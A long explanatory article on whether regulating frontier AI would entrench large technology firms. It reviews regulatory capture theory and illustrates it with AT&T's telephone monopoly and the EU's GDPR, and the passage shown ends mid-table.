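# Whether AI regulation and opposition to large technology firms can be pursued together: the regulatory capture argument in frontier AI

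## What regulatory capture is, and why it divides critics of large technology firms

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's influence on policymakers leads to policy that goes against the public interest. A harmful rule that no company sought is not capture, and neither is lobbying that leaves the public no worse off. Economists and political scientists developed the idea by studying railways, airlines, trucking and broadcasting. Since 2023 it has also been a standard objection to regulating artificial intelligence (AI).

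The regulatory capture objection divides critics of the large technology firms (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft), who agree that these companies have too much power. Some want governments to regulate advanced AI, much of which comes from the same firms or from other frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Large technology firms have helped to finance the frontier developers OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google is a frontier developer itself. Other critics answer that the biggest developers will help to write any such rules and end up with fewer competitors.

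### The argument in premises

Written out, the case against regulation runs as follows.

1. Large firms influence the rules that governments write for their industry.
2. Those rules impose fixed compliance costs, meaning costs of obeying that do not grow with a firm's size.
3. Fixed costs weigh most on small firms and so protect large ones from competition.
4. Therefore anyone who wants to weaken the large firms should oppose the regulation of AI.

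*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a paper on technology law, argues that the risk of capture arises because policymakers know they lack technical knowledge and turn to experts who work for dominant companies with interests of their own. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives capture as one reason against a central government regulator for AI, and adds that capture need not involve corruption. It also points to pressure from outside the industry. Lawyers, media companies, hospitals and universities all stand to lose from AI, and a regulator that served them would hold back AI companies, including the largest.

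The first three lines of the argument are factual claims, and the evidence for them is uneven. There is plenty of evidence for influence. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites one count in which industry had hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023, and another in which it accounted for 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission held that year. More recently, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to spend money on politics to influence AI rules, as Chalfant (2026) reports in *Debatable* for the news site Semafor. These figures do not cover what the companies were asking for.

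A rule's text determines whether it imposes fixed costs. A yearly audit costs about the same for a company with a thousand customers as for one with a million, while a levy on sales grows with sales, and some rules apply only to companies above a certain size. Fixed costs protect existing companies only in markets that new competitors would otherwise have entered.

Even if all three claims hold for some rule, the conclusion depends on three further assumptions. The first is that the firms use their influence to get strict rules. If they are pushing for weak rules or none, a critic who opposes regulation is giving them what they asked for. The second is that lost competition outweighs whatever harm the rule prevents. The third is that critics must accept or reject AI regulation as a whole, although legislators could often redraft a rule to spare small firms the cost.

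### Stigler's theory of regulation

Most versions of the argument go back to George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he proposed that, as a rule, an industry acquires its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, but readers have associated it with him ever since.

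Stigler started from the state's power to compel people, which companies lack. He listed four things an industry might want from that power: a subsidy, control over the entry of rivals, measures against substitute products (butter producers wanted margarine suppressed), and enforced prices. Control of entry is usually worth more to an industry than cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who share it. His example was the American quota on imported oil, which by his figures cost consumers $5 billion a year or more in higher prices, while $2.5 billion in cash would have been equally attractive to the industry. Refiners preferred the quota because they would have had to share the cash with every new refinery. He also noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk carrier to start since the board's creation in 1938.

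Stigler argued that voters tolerate regulation that favours an industry because its benefits are concentrated and its costs dispersed. Each consumer loses a little from an import quota, too little to justify learning about it and campaigning against it, while each refiner gains a great deal. A politician who refuses favours to ten large industries makes ten determined enemies, and most of the voters whose money he has saved never hear of it. Parties also need votes and resources, and an organised industry can provide some of both.

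Stigler had only limited evidence for his thesis. The best of it concerned the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to the roads. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where the roads were good, and where railways mostly ran long hauls, for which trucks competed less. Texas and Louisiana limited loads to 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one and did not compete. But Stigler conceded that his results on occupational licensing were not robust, and over half of the effects he estimated there were statistically insignificant.

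The article also fits the AI dispute less well than its reputation suggests, in two respects. Stigler argued that the established industry as a whole benefits from regulation, and he thought that politics favoured the small firms within it, because they have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of their daily consumption and the largest only 3.8%. So the theory predicts that regulation will protect incumbents (firms already established when a rule is made) against newcomers, but not that the biggest incumbent will gain most.

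The other difficulty is with new regulation. According to a 2021 essay in ProMarket, an online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, industries have opposed new rules too often for the theory to explain how regulation begins. Most AI rules are new or still only bills, so they fall where the theory is weakest.

### Raising rivals' costs

Stigler explained why an industry might want rules that hurt competitors. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) shows when a single dominant firm can profit from hurting them. A firm can drive rivals out by selling below cost, but it loses money throughout the price war, and more than its smaller rivals do. Raising rivals' costs is cheaper, and the firm gains immediately, even if the rivals survive. In Salop and Scheffman's example, a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

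Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small firms that take the market price as given. Let D(p) be what buyers want at price p, and S(p, a) what the fringe supplies at that price when the dominant firm pursues a cost-raising strategy to degree a. The dominant firm sells the remainder,

x = D(p) − S(p, a),

and its profit is px − C(x, a), where C includes whatever the strategy costs the firm itself. Higher costs reduce what the fringe will supply at any given price, so the dominant firm can sell the same quantity for more. The strategy is profitable if, with output unchanged, that price increase exceeds the increase in the dominant firm's own average cost. The price increase is larger when buyers cannot easily do without the product. It is also larger when the fringe had a good share of the market to begin with, so a firm with hardly any rivals gains little by burdening them.

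Salop and Scheffman distinguished harm to rivals from harm to consumers. A strategy that raises rivals' costs usually raises prices too, but if it also makes buyers value the product more, consumers can be better off even at the higher price. Defenders of safety standards would say that standards do this, because people will pay more for a system they can trust. Evidence is needed to show whether a particular standard has that effect.

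The model also concerns marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. An audit or a safety report does not change that cost, so it gives a small firm that stays in business no reason to produce less. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the earlier theory concentrated on variable costs, and they extend it to fixed costs. Fixed costs affect whether a firm enters the market or stays in it.

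All the numbers here are invented. A rule costs every AI company $2 million a year. One company has revenue of $10 million and another $10 billion, and before the rule each keeps 15% as profit. In the last row of the table, the rule has a size threshold and does not apply to companies with revenue below $100 million.

| Invented figures | Small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $10 million | $10 billion |
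| Profit before the rule | $1.5 million | $1.5 billion |
| $2 million as a share of revenue | 20% | 0.02% |
| Result under the rule, no threshold | loss of $0.5 million | profit of $1.498 billion |
| Result under the rule, with threshold | profit of $1.5 million | profit of $1.498 billion |

Without the threshold, the cost as a share of revenue is a thousand times larger for the small firm, and it turns the firm's profit into a loss. The firm closes unless it can raise its prices or find patient investors. With the threshold, the small firm pays nothing and the large firm has the same duties as before. However, a company that grows past $100 million takes on the full $2 million cost at once, about 13% of its profit, so it might prefer to stay small or sell itself to a larger firm. An exempt company may also have to pay for an audit because its customers insist on one. Still, at least for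 the two firms in the table, a rule with this kind of threshold has fixed costs but does not protect the large firm.

Now suppose there is no threshold, the small firm closes, and all its customers move to the large one. The large firm gains $10 million in revenue and $1.5 million in profit but pays $2 million for compliance, which leaves it $500,000 a year worse off. It therefore had good reason to lobby against the rule, even though the rule removed a competitor. If two such competitors had closed, the large firm would have gained $3 million in profit and ended up $1 million a year better off, so it would have had reason to support the rule.

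Economists would call the first outcome entrenchment, meaning that established firms' market position strengthens after a rule is adopted, whether or not they sought the rule. Entrenchment is an effect, and capture is one possible cause of it. Firms can also be entrenched by a law they fought, and may later come to like it. The economist W. Kip Viscusi thought this had happened with the American limits on cotton dust in textile mills. He wrote in 1992 that once the large firms had paid to comply, they stopped asking for changes, presumably because the expense now kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that the limits might have lasted for other reasons, such as inertia, public support, or the difficulty of changing policy in the United States. But even if Viscusi was right about the firms' motive, it arose after the rule was in place, so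 it cannot explain why the government adopted the rule.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Companies seldom campaign alone for a rule, which makes their motives harder to judge. The economist Bruce Yandle illustrated the usual coalition with bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Churchgoers supported the bans for moral reasons, while bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported them because the bans shut their legal competitors for a day. In *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Yandle (1983) found the same wish for protection among London weavers in the thirteenth century, who obtained a provision about cloth in the Magna Carta. In a passage reprinted by the economics blog Cafe Hayek (2025), he wrote that industry and labour want shelter from competition, technological change and losses, and that a carefully built regulation can provide it while citizens believe the regulation serves only the public. According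 to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, his larger claim was that social regulation lasts when both moral and commercial supporters demand it.

In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called large AI companies that favoured regulation "bootleggers" (Confino, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’ that want to regulate*). Wei and colleagues are wary of such charges when they come from companies that stand to benefit from them, and they include Andreessen's firm among their examples.

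The analogy shows that the sincerity of safety advocates does not indicate who will profit from the rule they want. But a bootlegger's support is weak evidence that a rule will fail, since a Sunday ban could reduce drinking and enrich smugglers at the same time. The R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, accepts that these alliances need not be cynical, because people in an industry may share the advocates' concerns, though it thinks the resulting regulations are the same either way. But the result depends on what the rule requires, and two coalitions with the same mix of motives can produce very different rules.

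### What would prove capture

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, both of Harvard University, think that scholars and commentators diagnose capture far too readily. Their definition, stricter than most, requires an industry to have consistently or repeatedly directed regulation away from the public interest and toward its own interest, through its own "intent and action". From this they draw three standards of proof. Someone who alleges capture should give an account of the public interest specific enough for others to disprove, show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's, and show that the industry pursued this shift deliberately and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

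Much of the classic literature does not meet these standards. Stigler advised economists to deduce a law's true purpose from its effects. But as the economist Roger Noll pointed out, every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas found in 1987 that American workplace-safety and environmental rules fell more heavily on small firms, and they called the rules predatory. Carpenter and Moss argue that the finding is only a statistical association, and that Bartel and Thomas inferred the predation. They are equally critical of how scholars have used an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, because the commission that enforced it would come to share the railways' view. The letter shows only that one interested lawyer expected the railways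 to capture the commission, though scholars have cited it for decades as evidence that they did.

Closer study can overturn a well-known example of capture. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters, and later writers attributed this to the quiet influence of existing stations that did not want new competitors. Moss and Carpenter, in the *Conclusion* to the same volume, summarise a re-examination that found essentially no evidence for this. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported the decision, because it kept costs down and reception clear.

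Carpenter and Moss admit that these standards will miss real cases, because companies rarely write down that they mean to harm the public. Even the case of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which they regard as the nearest thing to a complete demonstration, falls short of proving that the airlines' own actions caused the result. Identifying the public interest is also difficult. In an essay for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests reading it from statutes that Congress has passed, the President has signed and the courts have upheld. That works when an agency is suspected of bending a law, but it helps less when companies may have influenced the law itself, as in most of the fights over AI. In those cases, the conclusion will often be that capture is plausible but unproven.

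### Strict rules, weak rules and degrees of capture

Carpenter also named corrosive capture, which Stigler's followers had mostly ignored. In corrosive capture, firms obtain weak rules, weak enforcement or no rules at all, whereas in entry-barrier capture, established firms obtain strict rules that keep competitors out. One tool of corrosive capture is preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for instance, two federal banking regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not bind the banks they supervised.

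Moss and Carpenter think corrosive capture is now probably much more common than the entry-barrier kind, partly because companies can more easily agree to lobby for it. Nearly every company gains from lighter regulation, while a barrier to entry helps some firms and hurts others. Their judgement is based on case studies, mostly American, and nobody has counted how often each kind occurs. If it holds for AI, a critic who opposes AI rules to thwart the large firms would be helping those firms get what they want.

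Capture also comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter call it weak if the rule's benefits to the public still outweigh its costs by enough to make it worth having, even after the losses caused by industry influence, and strong if they do not. Only strong capture justifies removing the rule. But if strong capture is also corrosive, meaning that the industry has used its influence to weaken regulation, removing the rule would weaken regulation further, as the industry wanted. It may then be better to replace the rule or the agency.

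Much of the disagreement among critics of large technology firms is about the sizes of B and C. Those who most fear that a few companies will control AI count any loss of competition as a very large C, while those who are more afraid of accidents and misuse put a high value on B. The two groups can agree on every fact about a bill and still disagree about whether to pass it.

### What policy experts feared in early 2024

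Wei and colleagues tried to find out what capture of American AI policy would look like by interviewing people who watched the process. They held 17 sessions of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024, one of them with a group. Two sessions were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and researchers, six with American civil society organisations, and four with similar organisations in the European Union and the United Kingdom. The researchers chose people for their expertise, partly through referrals and convenience, and approached nobody who then worked for a company developing general-purpose AI models.

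Agenda-setting was the form of industry influence that interviewees mentioned most often, coming up in 15 of the 17 sessions. They meant shaping officials' views of which problems deserve attention and which remedies are possible, for example by arguing that regulation would mean losing a race with China. Advocacy, which includes private meetings and dinners as well as formal lobbying, came up in 13 sessions. Influence through academic research that companies fund came up in ten, and control of information, such as withholding details of how a company trained a model, in nine. The status of technology executives, whom some politicians enjoy spending time with, came up in seven sessions, as did the media.

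Most interviewees feared that regulation would be too weak or absent. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of these doubted that it was happening. One, an executive at an American think tank, said that AI developers had not yet made a commercial success of their products and so were not trying to protect a market position through regulation. That reason no longer holds. The other, an economist, said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. This still applies to companies that train frontier models, but much less to small firms that adapt or sell existing ones. A former congressional staffer did describe Salop and Scheffman's strategy, saying that large companies might want their existing practices written into law so that competitors would have to spend as much as they did.

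Most interviewees did not think that American AI policy was captured at the time, and Wei and colleagues warned against calling it captured while the debates were still going on. No rules for general-purpose AI were being enforced in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union, so the interviewees could describe lobbying but say little about its results. The sample also leaves out the people who know best what the companies wanted. The study is good evidence that the policy community of early 2024 worried more about corrosive capture than about entry barriers, but much weaker evidence about which of the two the companies were pursuing.

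### Four questions for each case

General theory cannot settle whether a particular AI rule would weaken the large firms or protect them. For any one rule, the answer depends on four questions.

1. What did the incumbents want? Public statements are not enough to go on. Wei and colleagues note that many companies which support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Amendments, lobbying records and lawsuits are better evidence.
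2. What did the rule require, and of whom? The answer covers the size of the cost, whether it is fixed, and whether small firms are exempt.
3. Who gained? Market shares, prices and the entry of new firms can show entrenchment, but they cannot show by themselves that anyone sought it.
4. What would have happened without the rule? A market may have been concentrating for years before the law arrived, and in the absence of a federal rule companies may face stricter state laws. The only way to separate the effect of the rule from the trend is to compare it with a similar market that had no such rule, or with the same market before it.

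## Telephone regulation and AT&T, 1907 to 1984

For most of the twentieth century, the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) ran most of the American telephone system under regulation that its president had asked for. AT&T was the parent of the Bell System, a group of local telephone companies with a common long-distance network and their own equipment maker, Western Electric. AT&T published its reasons for seeking regulation, so there is unusually good evidence of what it wanted. It is harder to tell whether regulation produced the monopoly.

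### Competition before regulation

Alexander Graham Bell's patents kept competitors out until they expired in 1893 and 1894. Thousands of independent companies then set up telephone exchanges, often in cities where Bell already had one. The rival systems usually did not connect, so a shopkeeper who wanted to reach every customer needed two telephones. *ヴェイル時代のベル・システム*, a Japanese study by Yamaguchi (山口) of the Bell System in this period, puts Bell's market share at 55.5% in 1902 and 49.2% in 1907.

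Competition spread the telephone and made it cheaper. *Telecommunications Regulation in U.S. States* (Wallsten 2007) cites earlier research finding that the number of telephones grew by 6.3% a year in the last decade of patent protection and by 20 to 30% a year in the decade after, while prices fell by nearly half. Even customers who paid for both systems could get more for their money. *Universal Service* (Mueller 1997) reports that a business in Indianapolis paid $72 a year in 1898 to reach 2,286 other subscribers. After a competitor arrived, it could subscribe to both systems for $94 a year and reach 21,000.

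### Vail's case for a regulated monopoly

Theodore Vail returned to the presidency of AT&T in 1907 and campaigned for "One System, One Policy, Universal Service" in annual reports that the company sent to thousands of newspapers. He argued that a telephone is worth more the more people it reaches, so unconnected systems give everyone worse service. He also argued that such systems cannot really compete, because they reach different people and so cannot replace each other, and that only a single company could keep a national network compatible. Vail accepted that such a company would need a substitute for competition, and proposed that expert commissions regulate its rates and service.

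*For Public Control*, a newspaper report from the time, reports that Vail said public regulation "has come to stay" and ought to stay. He wrote in the 1910 annual report that a regulated monopoly could serve the public better and at less cost than competition or government ownership. The libertarian site Mises Wire reprints that passage as evidence of his motives.

But Vail opposed some kinds of regulation. Many state officials wanted to make competing systems connect with each other, which would have given customers a single network without a monopoly. Vail called this a confiscation of AT&T's property. He also supported rate regulation partly to avoid worse alternatives. According to Wallsten, utilities preferred state commissions to city governments, which were often harsher, though most would have preferred no rate regulation. AT&T was keener on regulation than most because it saw it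 as a way to get an officially approved monopoly.

By Wallsten's count, one state had an agency regulating telephones in 1902, and 39 did by 1913. Some of these agencies directly controlled which companies could enter the market. In 1912 the Ohio commission refused to let a new company serve the village of New Washington, although it offered lower rates and had the village government's support. That year an Ohio judge held that the state's utilities law was meant to confine service to "one well regulated company". The barrier in Ohio was a licence, whereas the usual argument against AI rules concerns fixed compliance costs. Even a small company that could easily have afforded to comply could not enter without a licence. This protected whichever company had arrived first, which in rural Ohio might be one independent of AT&T.

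Wallsten tested the effect of the new agencies by combining AT&T's own surveys of state regulators with census figures for 1902, 1907 and 1912. His estimates imply that a state which had regulated telephones for ten years had about three fewer telephones per 100 people, against a national average of about six over the period. States that required a regulator's approval for mergers had about three more. These are correlations from an early draft. Wallsten controlled for lasting differences between states, such as the poverty of the South, but a change within a state could have affected both its laws and its number of telephones. Still, the results suggest that the content of the rules mattered, and that rules slowing AT&T's purchases of its competitors may have helped the network grow.

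### The Kingsbury Commitment and the Willis-Graham Act

By late 1913 AT&T faced a federal antitrust suit and a plan in Congress to nationalise the long-distance lines. On 19 December its vice-president, Nathan Kingsbury, made three promises in a letter to the Justice Department, later called the Kingsbury Commitment. AT&T would sell its controlling stake in the telegraph company Western Union, stop buying independent telephone companies that competed with it, and let independents use its long-distance lines. In *Woodrow Wilson to James Clark McReynolds* (1913), a letter to his attorney general, President Wilson called it "very gratifying" that AT&T had volunteered to adjust to competition.

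Later accounts disagree about what AT&T conceded. Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance* describes a weaker promise, that AT&T would forgo a purchase only if the Interstate Commerce Commission objected. The commission had been the federal regulator of interstate telephone service since 1910. *100th Anniversary of the Kingsbury Commitment* treats the letter as an early federal step towards connecting competing networks.

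The terms of connection that Mueller describes were poor. They covered only exchanges more than 50 miles apart, although 95% of calls went shorter distances. An independent had to build its own line to the nearest Bell exchange and pay ten cents a call on top of the normal charge, two or three times the surcharge that state commissions usually set. Its subscribers could call Bell's subscribers but could not receive calls from them. Mueller found no evidence that any sizeable independent accepted these terms.

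The ban on purchases had more effect, but the Justice Department soon allowed exceptions. It let Bell trade territories with an independent company, giving each a monopoly in its own area, if Bell gained no telephones overall and the public approved. Mueller's figures for cities of more than 5,000 people show that local competition disappeared quickly.

| 1 January | Cities with competing telephone systems |
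|---|---|
| 1894 | 28 |
| 1904 | 483 |
| 1907 | 466 |
| 1910 | 443 |
| 1914 | 293 |
| 1918 | 147 |

In 1921 Congress removed the remaining legal obstacle to telephone mergers. The Willis-Graham Act let competing companies merge with the Interstate Commerce Commission's approval, even where antitrust law would have forbidden it. Bell and the independents both lobbied for the Act, and its sponsor told the Senate that one regulated system was better than two even if it charged more. The last competing local systems had gone by the mid-1920s. Most of the decline in competition came before the Act, so the Act cannot explain it, though the state commissions might explain part of it.

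A 1995 U.S. Senate report describes AT&T as the only provider of long-distance service by 1934. The independents kept their local territories. In 1976 Bell held $70.4 billion of the industry's $87.4 billion in plant, or about 81%, according to industry figures in *Communications* (1976), a file at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library. This is a share of investment, so it is only roughly comparable with the 49.2% figure for 1907.

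### The Communications Act of 1934

The Communications Act moved federal telephone regulation from the Interstate Commerce Commission, which had little time for anything but railways, to a new Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The Act required companies to keep their charges reasonable and to get the FCC's approval before building new interstate lines. The approval requirement gave the FCC control over entry into the market, though the Act did not say that AT&T should have a monopoly.

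The Act's origins do not fit well with the account of the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, which counts the Act among the steps by which AT&T secured its dominance with officials' help. Mueller shows that the House committee behind the Act thought federal regulation of AT&T had been nominal, and the committee's special counsel described the company as "more powerful and skilled than any State government". Between 1935 and 1945 the FCC obtained a series of cuts in AT&T's long-distance rates, regulating the monopoly's prices as Vail had proposed but leaving the monopoly in place.

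### How the FCC protected the monopoly and then opened it

AT&T's terms of service, which it filed with the FCC, forbade customers to attach anything to their telephones unless the company had supplied it. The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that clipped onto the mouthpiece so that people nearby could not overhear a call. Its maker complained to the FCC in 1948, and in 1955 the commission sided with AT&T. A federal appeals court reversed the decision in 1956, holding that subscribers could use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

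In 1968 the FCC applied the same principle to the Carterfone, a device that linked two-way radios to the telephone network, and struck down AT&T's restriction altogether. The telephone companies then required customers to connect their own equipment through protective devices that the companies supplied. In the 1970s the FCC replaced this requirement with a registration scheme that let approved equipment connect directly.

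The FCC also let competitors into long-distance service. In 1969 it allowed MCI, a small company that used microwave radio, to offer private lines, which are channels leased to a single customer. It opened that market to other companies in 1971. The FCC intended to limit competition to private lines, and when MCI began selling ordinary long-distance calls in 1975, it tried to stop the company. An appeals court overruled the FCC in 1977.

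Computers were beginning to use telephone lines, which raised the problem that AT&T might extend its monopoly to computing. The FCC responded with two proceedings called the Computer Inquiries. In the first, which began in 1966, it declined to regulate data processing. In the second, which began in 1976, it decided in 1980 to lift rate regulation from services that process information as well as carry it, and from the sale of telephones and other customer equipment. The FCC required AT&T to sell these through a separate subsidiary so that it could not charge their costs to its telephone customers.

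All of this happened under the Act of 1934. A regulator that had protected an incumbent for decades changed course without new instructions from Congress, which weakens the argument against creating regulators on the grounds that industry will capture them permanently. Some of the pressure came from the courts, and some from large business customers, who stood to save a good deal of money and were as well organised as the industry.

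The example has its limits. Almost half a century passed between the Willis-Graham Act and the Carterfone decision, and at two important points a court had to push the FCC further than it wanted to go. It is also uncertain whether the FCC had been captured. Its officials may have believed, as many people did, that telephone service was a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. If so, they later changed their minds, and the episode shows less about how an agency escapes an industry's influence.

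### AT&T's attempt to change the law in 1976

AT&T responded by asking Congress to overrule the FCC. The Consumer Communications Reform Act, introduced in March 1976, would have declared that the interstate network was a natural monopoly and that duplicate interstate services were against the public interest. A new carrier would have had to show that it would not duplicate an existing service or raise costs for telephone users. The states would have regained authority over customers' equipment, making that equipment harder to sell nationally. Reason's *Playing Monopoly…For Real*, a hostile account in a libertarian magazine, adds that AT&T could have bought the companies the bill would have put out of business.

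The independent companies and the telephone workers' unions also supported the bill. In their briefing for the White House, in a second folder of the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Communications* (1976) papers, they argued that long-distance calls and business services subsidised home telephones and that competition would end the subsidy. The industry claimed that basic local rates might have to rise by more than 70%, but admitted it did not expect the full increase soon or at any particular time. It also complained that the FCC was now protecting the newcomers, saying the commission had delayed AT&T's lower private-line rates for about 15 months while letting competitors change theirs on a day's notice.

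Supporters reintroduced the bill in January 1977, as Williams (1977) records in *Consumer Communications Reform (H.R.8, S.30)*, but Congress never passed it. This failure is hard to reconcile with the idea that a large regulated company gets the laws it wants. AT&T had nearly the whole industry behind it, as it had in 1921, but this time it already had competitors whom the bill would have harmed, and customers who wanted to keep those competitors.

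### The antitrust suit and the break-up

The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1974, alleging that the company used its control of local networks to obstruct competitors in long-distance service and equipment, who could not reach customers without connecting to those networks. AT&T argued that FCC regulation exempted its conduct from antitrust law, but the trial court disagreed. The two sides settled in January 1982. The court entered the decree on 24 August 1982, according to the House Judiciary Committee's report on the *Antitrust and Communications Reform Act of 1994* (1994). On 1 January 1984 AT&T gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven regional firms. It kept its long-distance business, Western Electric and its research laboratories.

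Before the break-up, opponents warned about its effect on local service. A briefing for Congress, *The Telecommunications Act of 1982 (H.R. 5158, 97th Congress)*, set out opposing views on whether the local companies would survive and what would happen to their rates. Mueller's figures show no fall in the share of households with a telephone, which was about 92% just before the break-up and 94% in the 1990s, but they do not show what those households paid.

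### Whether AT&T's monopoly was the result of capture

Patents explain Bell's first monopoly but not its second, because Bell lost half the market once the patents expired. AT&T later bought rights to the loading coil, an invention that let calls travel further. This helped AT&T in long-distance service but would not have stopped a local competitor.

Scale economies are a better candidate, but Mueller's study of the mergers in Buffalo, Los Angeles and Kentucky found that they did not make service cheaper. Telephone systems became more complicated to run as they grew, and both companies wanted to merge so they could raise rates. The number of people they could call drew customers to a single system. In Buffalo the independent company advertised local control and lower rates and installed automatic switching, but still lost subscribers to Bell's larger exchange. In nearby Jamestown, where the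 independent was larger, it gained subscribers.

This network effect is the most serious alternative to the capture explanation. Local users wanted one system, and Kentucky's voters approved telephone mergers in 1917 with 63% of the vote. Connecting the rival companies' systems would have served the same purpose without a merger, but AT&T resisted connection in the cities. In 1912 the head of a Bell company in the South wrote that both companies in Kentucky would have to carry on until people tired of two systems and agreed to a merger with "fair rates". AT&T also had a real technical argument against connection. An engineer's report for Los Angeles in 1914 estimated that connecting the city's two systems would cost about a third of their combined revenue each year.

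The aim of universal service explains much less than AT&T claimed in 1976. Vail had used the phrase to mean that all subscribers should be able to call one another. AT&T later used it to mean a telephone in every home, and credited that goal to the Act of 1934. Mueller found nothing about household coverage in the records of the Act's passage. Competition had already brought telephones to 39% of American farms by 1920, and to 86% of farms in Iowa. Regulators did use long-distance revenue to hold down local rates, but they did so on a large scale only after 1965, when at least 80% of households already had a telephone.

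By the standards of Carpenter and Moss, AT&T's intent is well documented, and the Ohio refusals and the Willis-Graham Act of 1921 moved policy towards what it wanted. The evidence that AT&T caused these changes is weaker, because voters, city governments and the independents often wanted the mergers too. Entry-barrier capture is therefore a plausible but unproven description of state regulation and the Willis-Graham Act, and it fits the Communications Act poorly. The independents' part in the 1921 campaign is consistent with Stigler's view that regulation serves an established industry as a whole.

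### Regulation and antitrust on the same firm

Governments used both regulation and antitrust against AT&T for most of this period, often at cross purposes. In 1913 an antitrust threat stopped its purchases of competitors, while state commissions were encouraging mergers and refusing to license new companies. Congress settled the conflict in 1921 by exempting approved mergers from antitrust law. A second federal suit, filed in 1949, sought to separate Western Electric from AT&T. The 1956 settlement left the Bell System whole but confined it to regulated communications.

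Regulation and antitrust worked together in the 1970s because they dealt with different parts of the same problem. The FCC's decisions gave MCI and the equipment makers a legal right to compete. But as long as AT&T owned the local exchanges, it had an incentive to make their connections slow, expensive or unreliable, and the FCC had to deal with each complaint separately. The break-up gave the local exchanges to companies that were not in the long-distance business and so had no reason to favour AT&T. These companies were monopolies themselves, so the decree had to require them to connect every long-distance carrier on equal terms. That requirement was a form of regulation. A federal judge supervised it, and Congress was still debating a bill to replace it in 1994.

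## The EU's data protection law and the market share of large platforms

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organisations handle information about people in the European Union (EU). The EU adopted it in April 2016, and it took effect on 25 May 2018. Large technology firms lobbied to weaken the draft, yet researchers found that Google's share of several markets rose after the law took effect. Unlike the Ohio telephone commission, the authorities that enforce the GDPR cannot keep a company out of a market by refusing it a licence. If the law protected large firms, it must have done so through the costs it imposed or through how other companies reacted to it.

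### What the law requires

The GDPR defines personal data broadly enough to include IP addresses and the identifiers in cookies, the small files that let a website or an advertiser recognise a browser. A company needs one of six legal bases to use such data. Regulators consider consent the most appropriate one for websites and advertising companies, as Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg explain in *Privacy & market concentration* (2022). Consent is valid only if people opt in, and the request must list the purposes and every outside company that will process the data.

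Companies must also collect no more data than they need, audit their own use of it, keep it secure and report breaches. People have the right to see, correct, delete and transfer their data. These duties are largely the same for companies of every size and also apply to foreign companies that target people in the EU.

*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) reports that the maximum fine under the earlier national laws ranged from €12,000 to €600,000. The GDPR raised it to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore twice the turnover of a company that turns over €10 million, but only 4% for one that turns over €10 billion. Regulators have to keep fines proportionate, so the smaller company should not expect to pay the full €20 million.

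A website can also share liability for violations by the outside companies it uses, which gives it a reason to choose them carefully. National authorities enforce the law. When a company operates in several EU countries, the authority in the country of its main establishment takes the lead, which for Google and Facebook is the Irish authority.

### What the large firms lobbied for

The European Commission published its draft of the law in January 2012. American technology companies and their trade associations then pressed for a narrower definition of personal data and looser consent rules. In 2013 activists compared lobbying papers with amendments and found that members of the European Parliament had copied passages from Amazon, eBay and the American Chamber of Commerce, among others, into the amendments they proposed.

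The companies sought lighter duties, which is the aim of corrosive capture rather than of capture that creates entry barriers, and they lost on the main points. The final law kept a broad definition of personal data and set the maximum fine at 4% of turnover, twice what the Commission had first proposed.

### Websites and their vendors

Most websites use outside companies, known as vendors, to sell advertising, count visitors, host videos or add social media buttons. When a page loads, the visitor's browser contacts the vendors' servers, so researchers can see which vendors a site uses. Johnson and colleagues recorded these contacts for 27,303 websites, drawn from the 2,000 most popular in each of the 28 countries then in the EU, in the United States, in Canada and worldwide. They scanned the sites once just before the GDPR took effect and 13 more times by early December 2018. They used a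 connection that made their browser appear to be in France.

The average site used 14.5 vendors before the law took effect and 12.4 a week later, a fall of about 15%. Three quarters of the fall came within days of the deadline. The number of advertising vendors per site fell the most, by 24%.

To measure concentration, Johnson and colleagues used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI),

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²,

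where each s is one vendor's percentage share of all the links between websites and vendors. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market with many small vendors scores close to zero. If every vendor lost the same percentage of its websites, the index would not change. It rose because websites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones.

| Market | HHI before | HHI one week after | Change after one week | Change by December 2018 |
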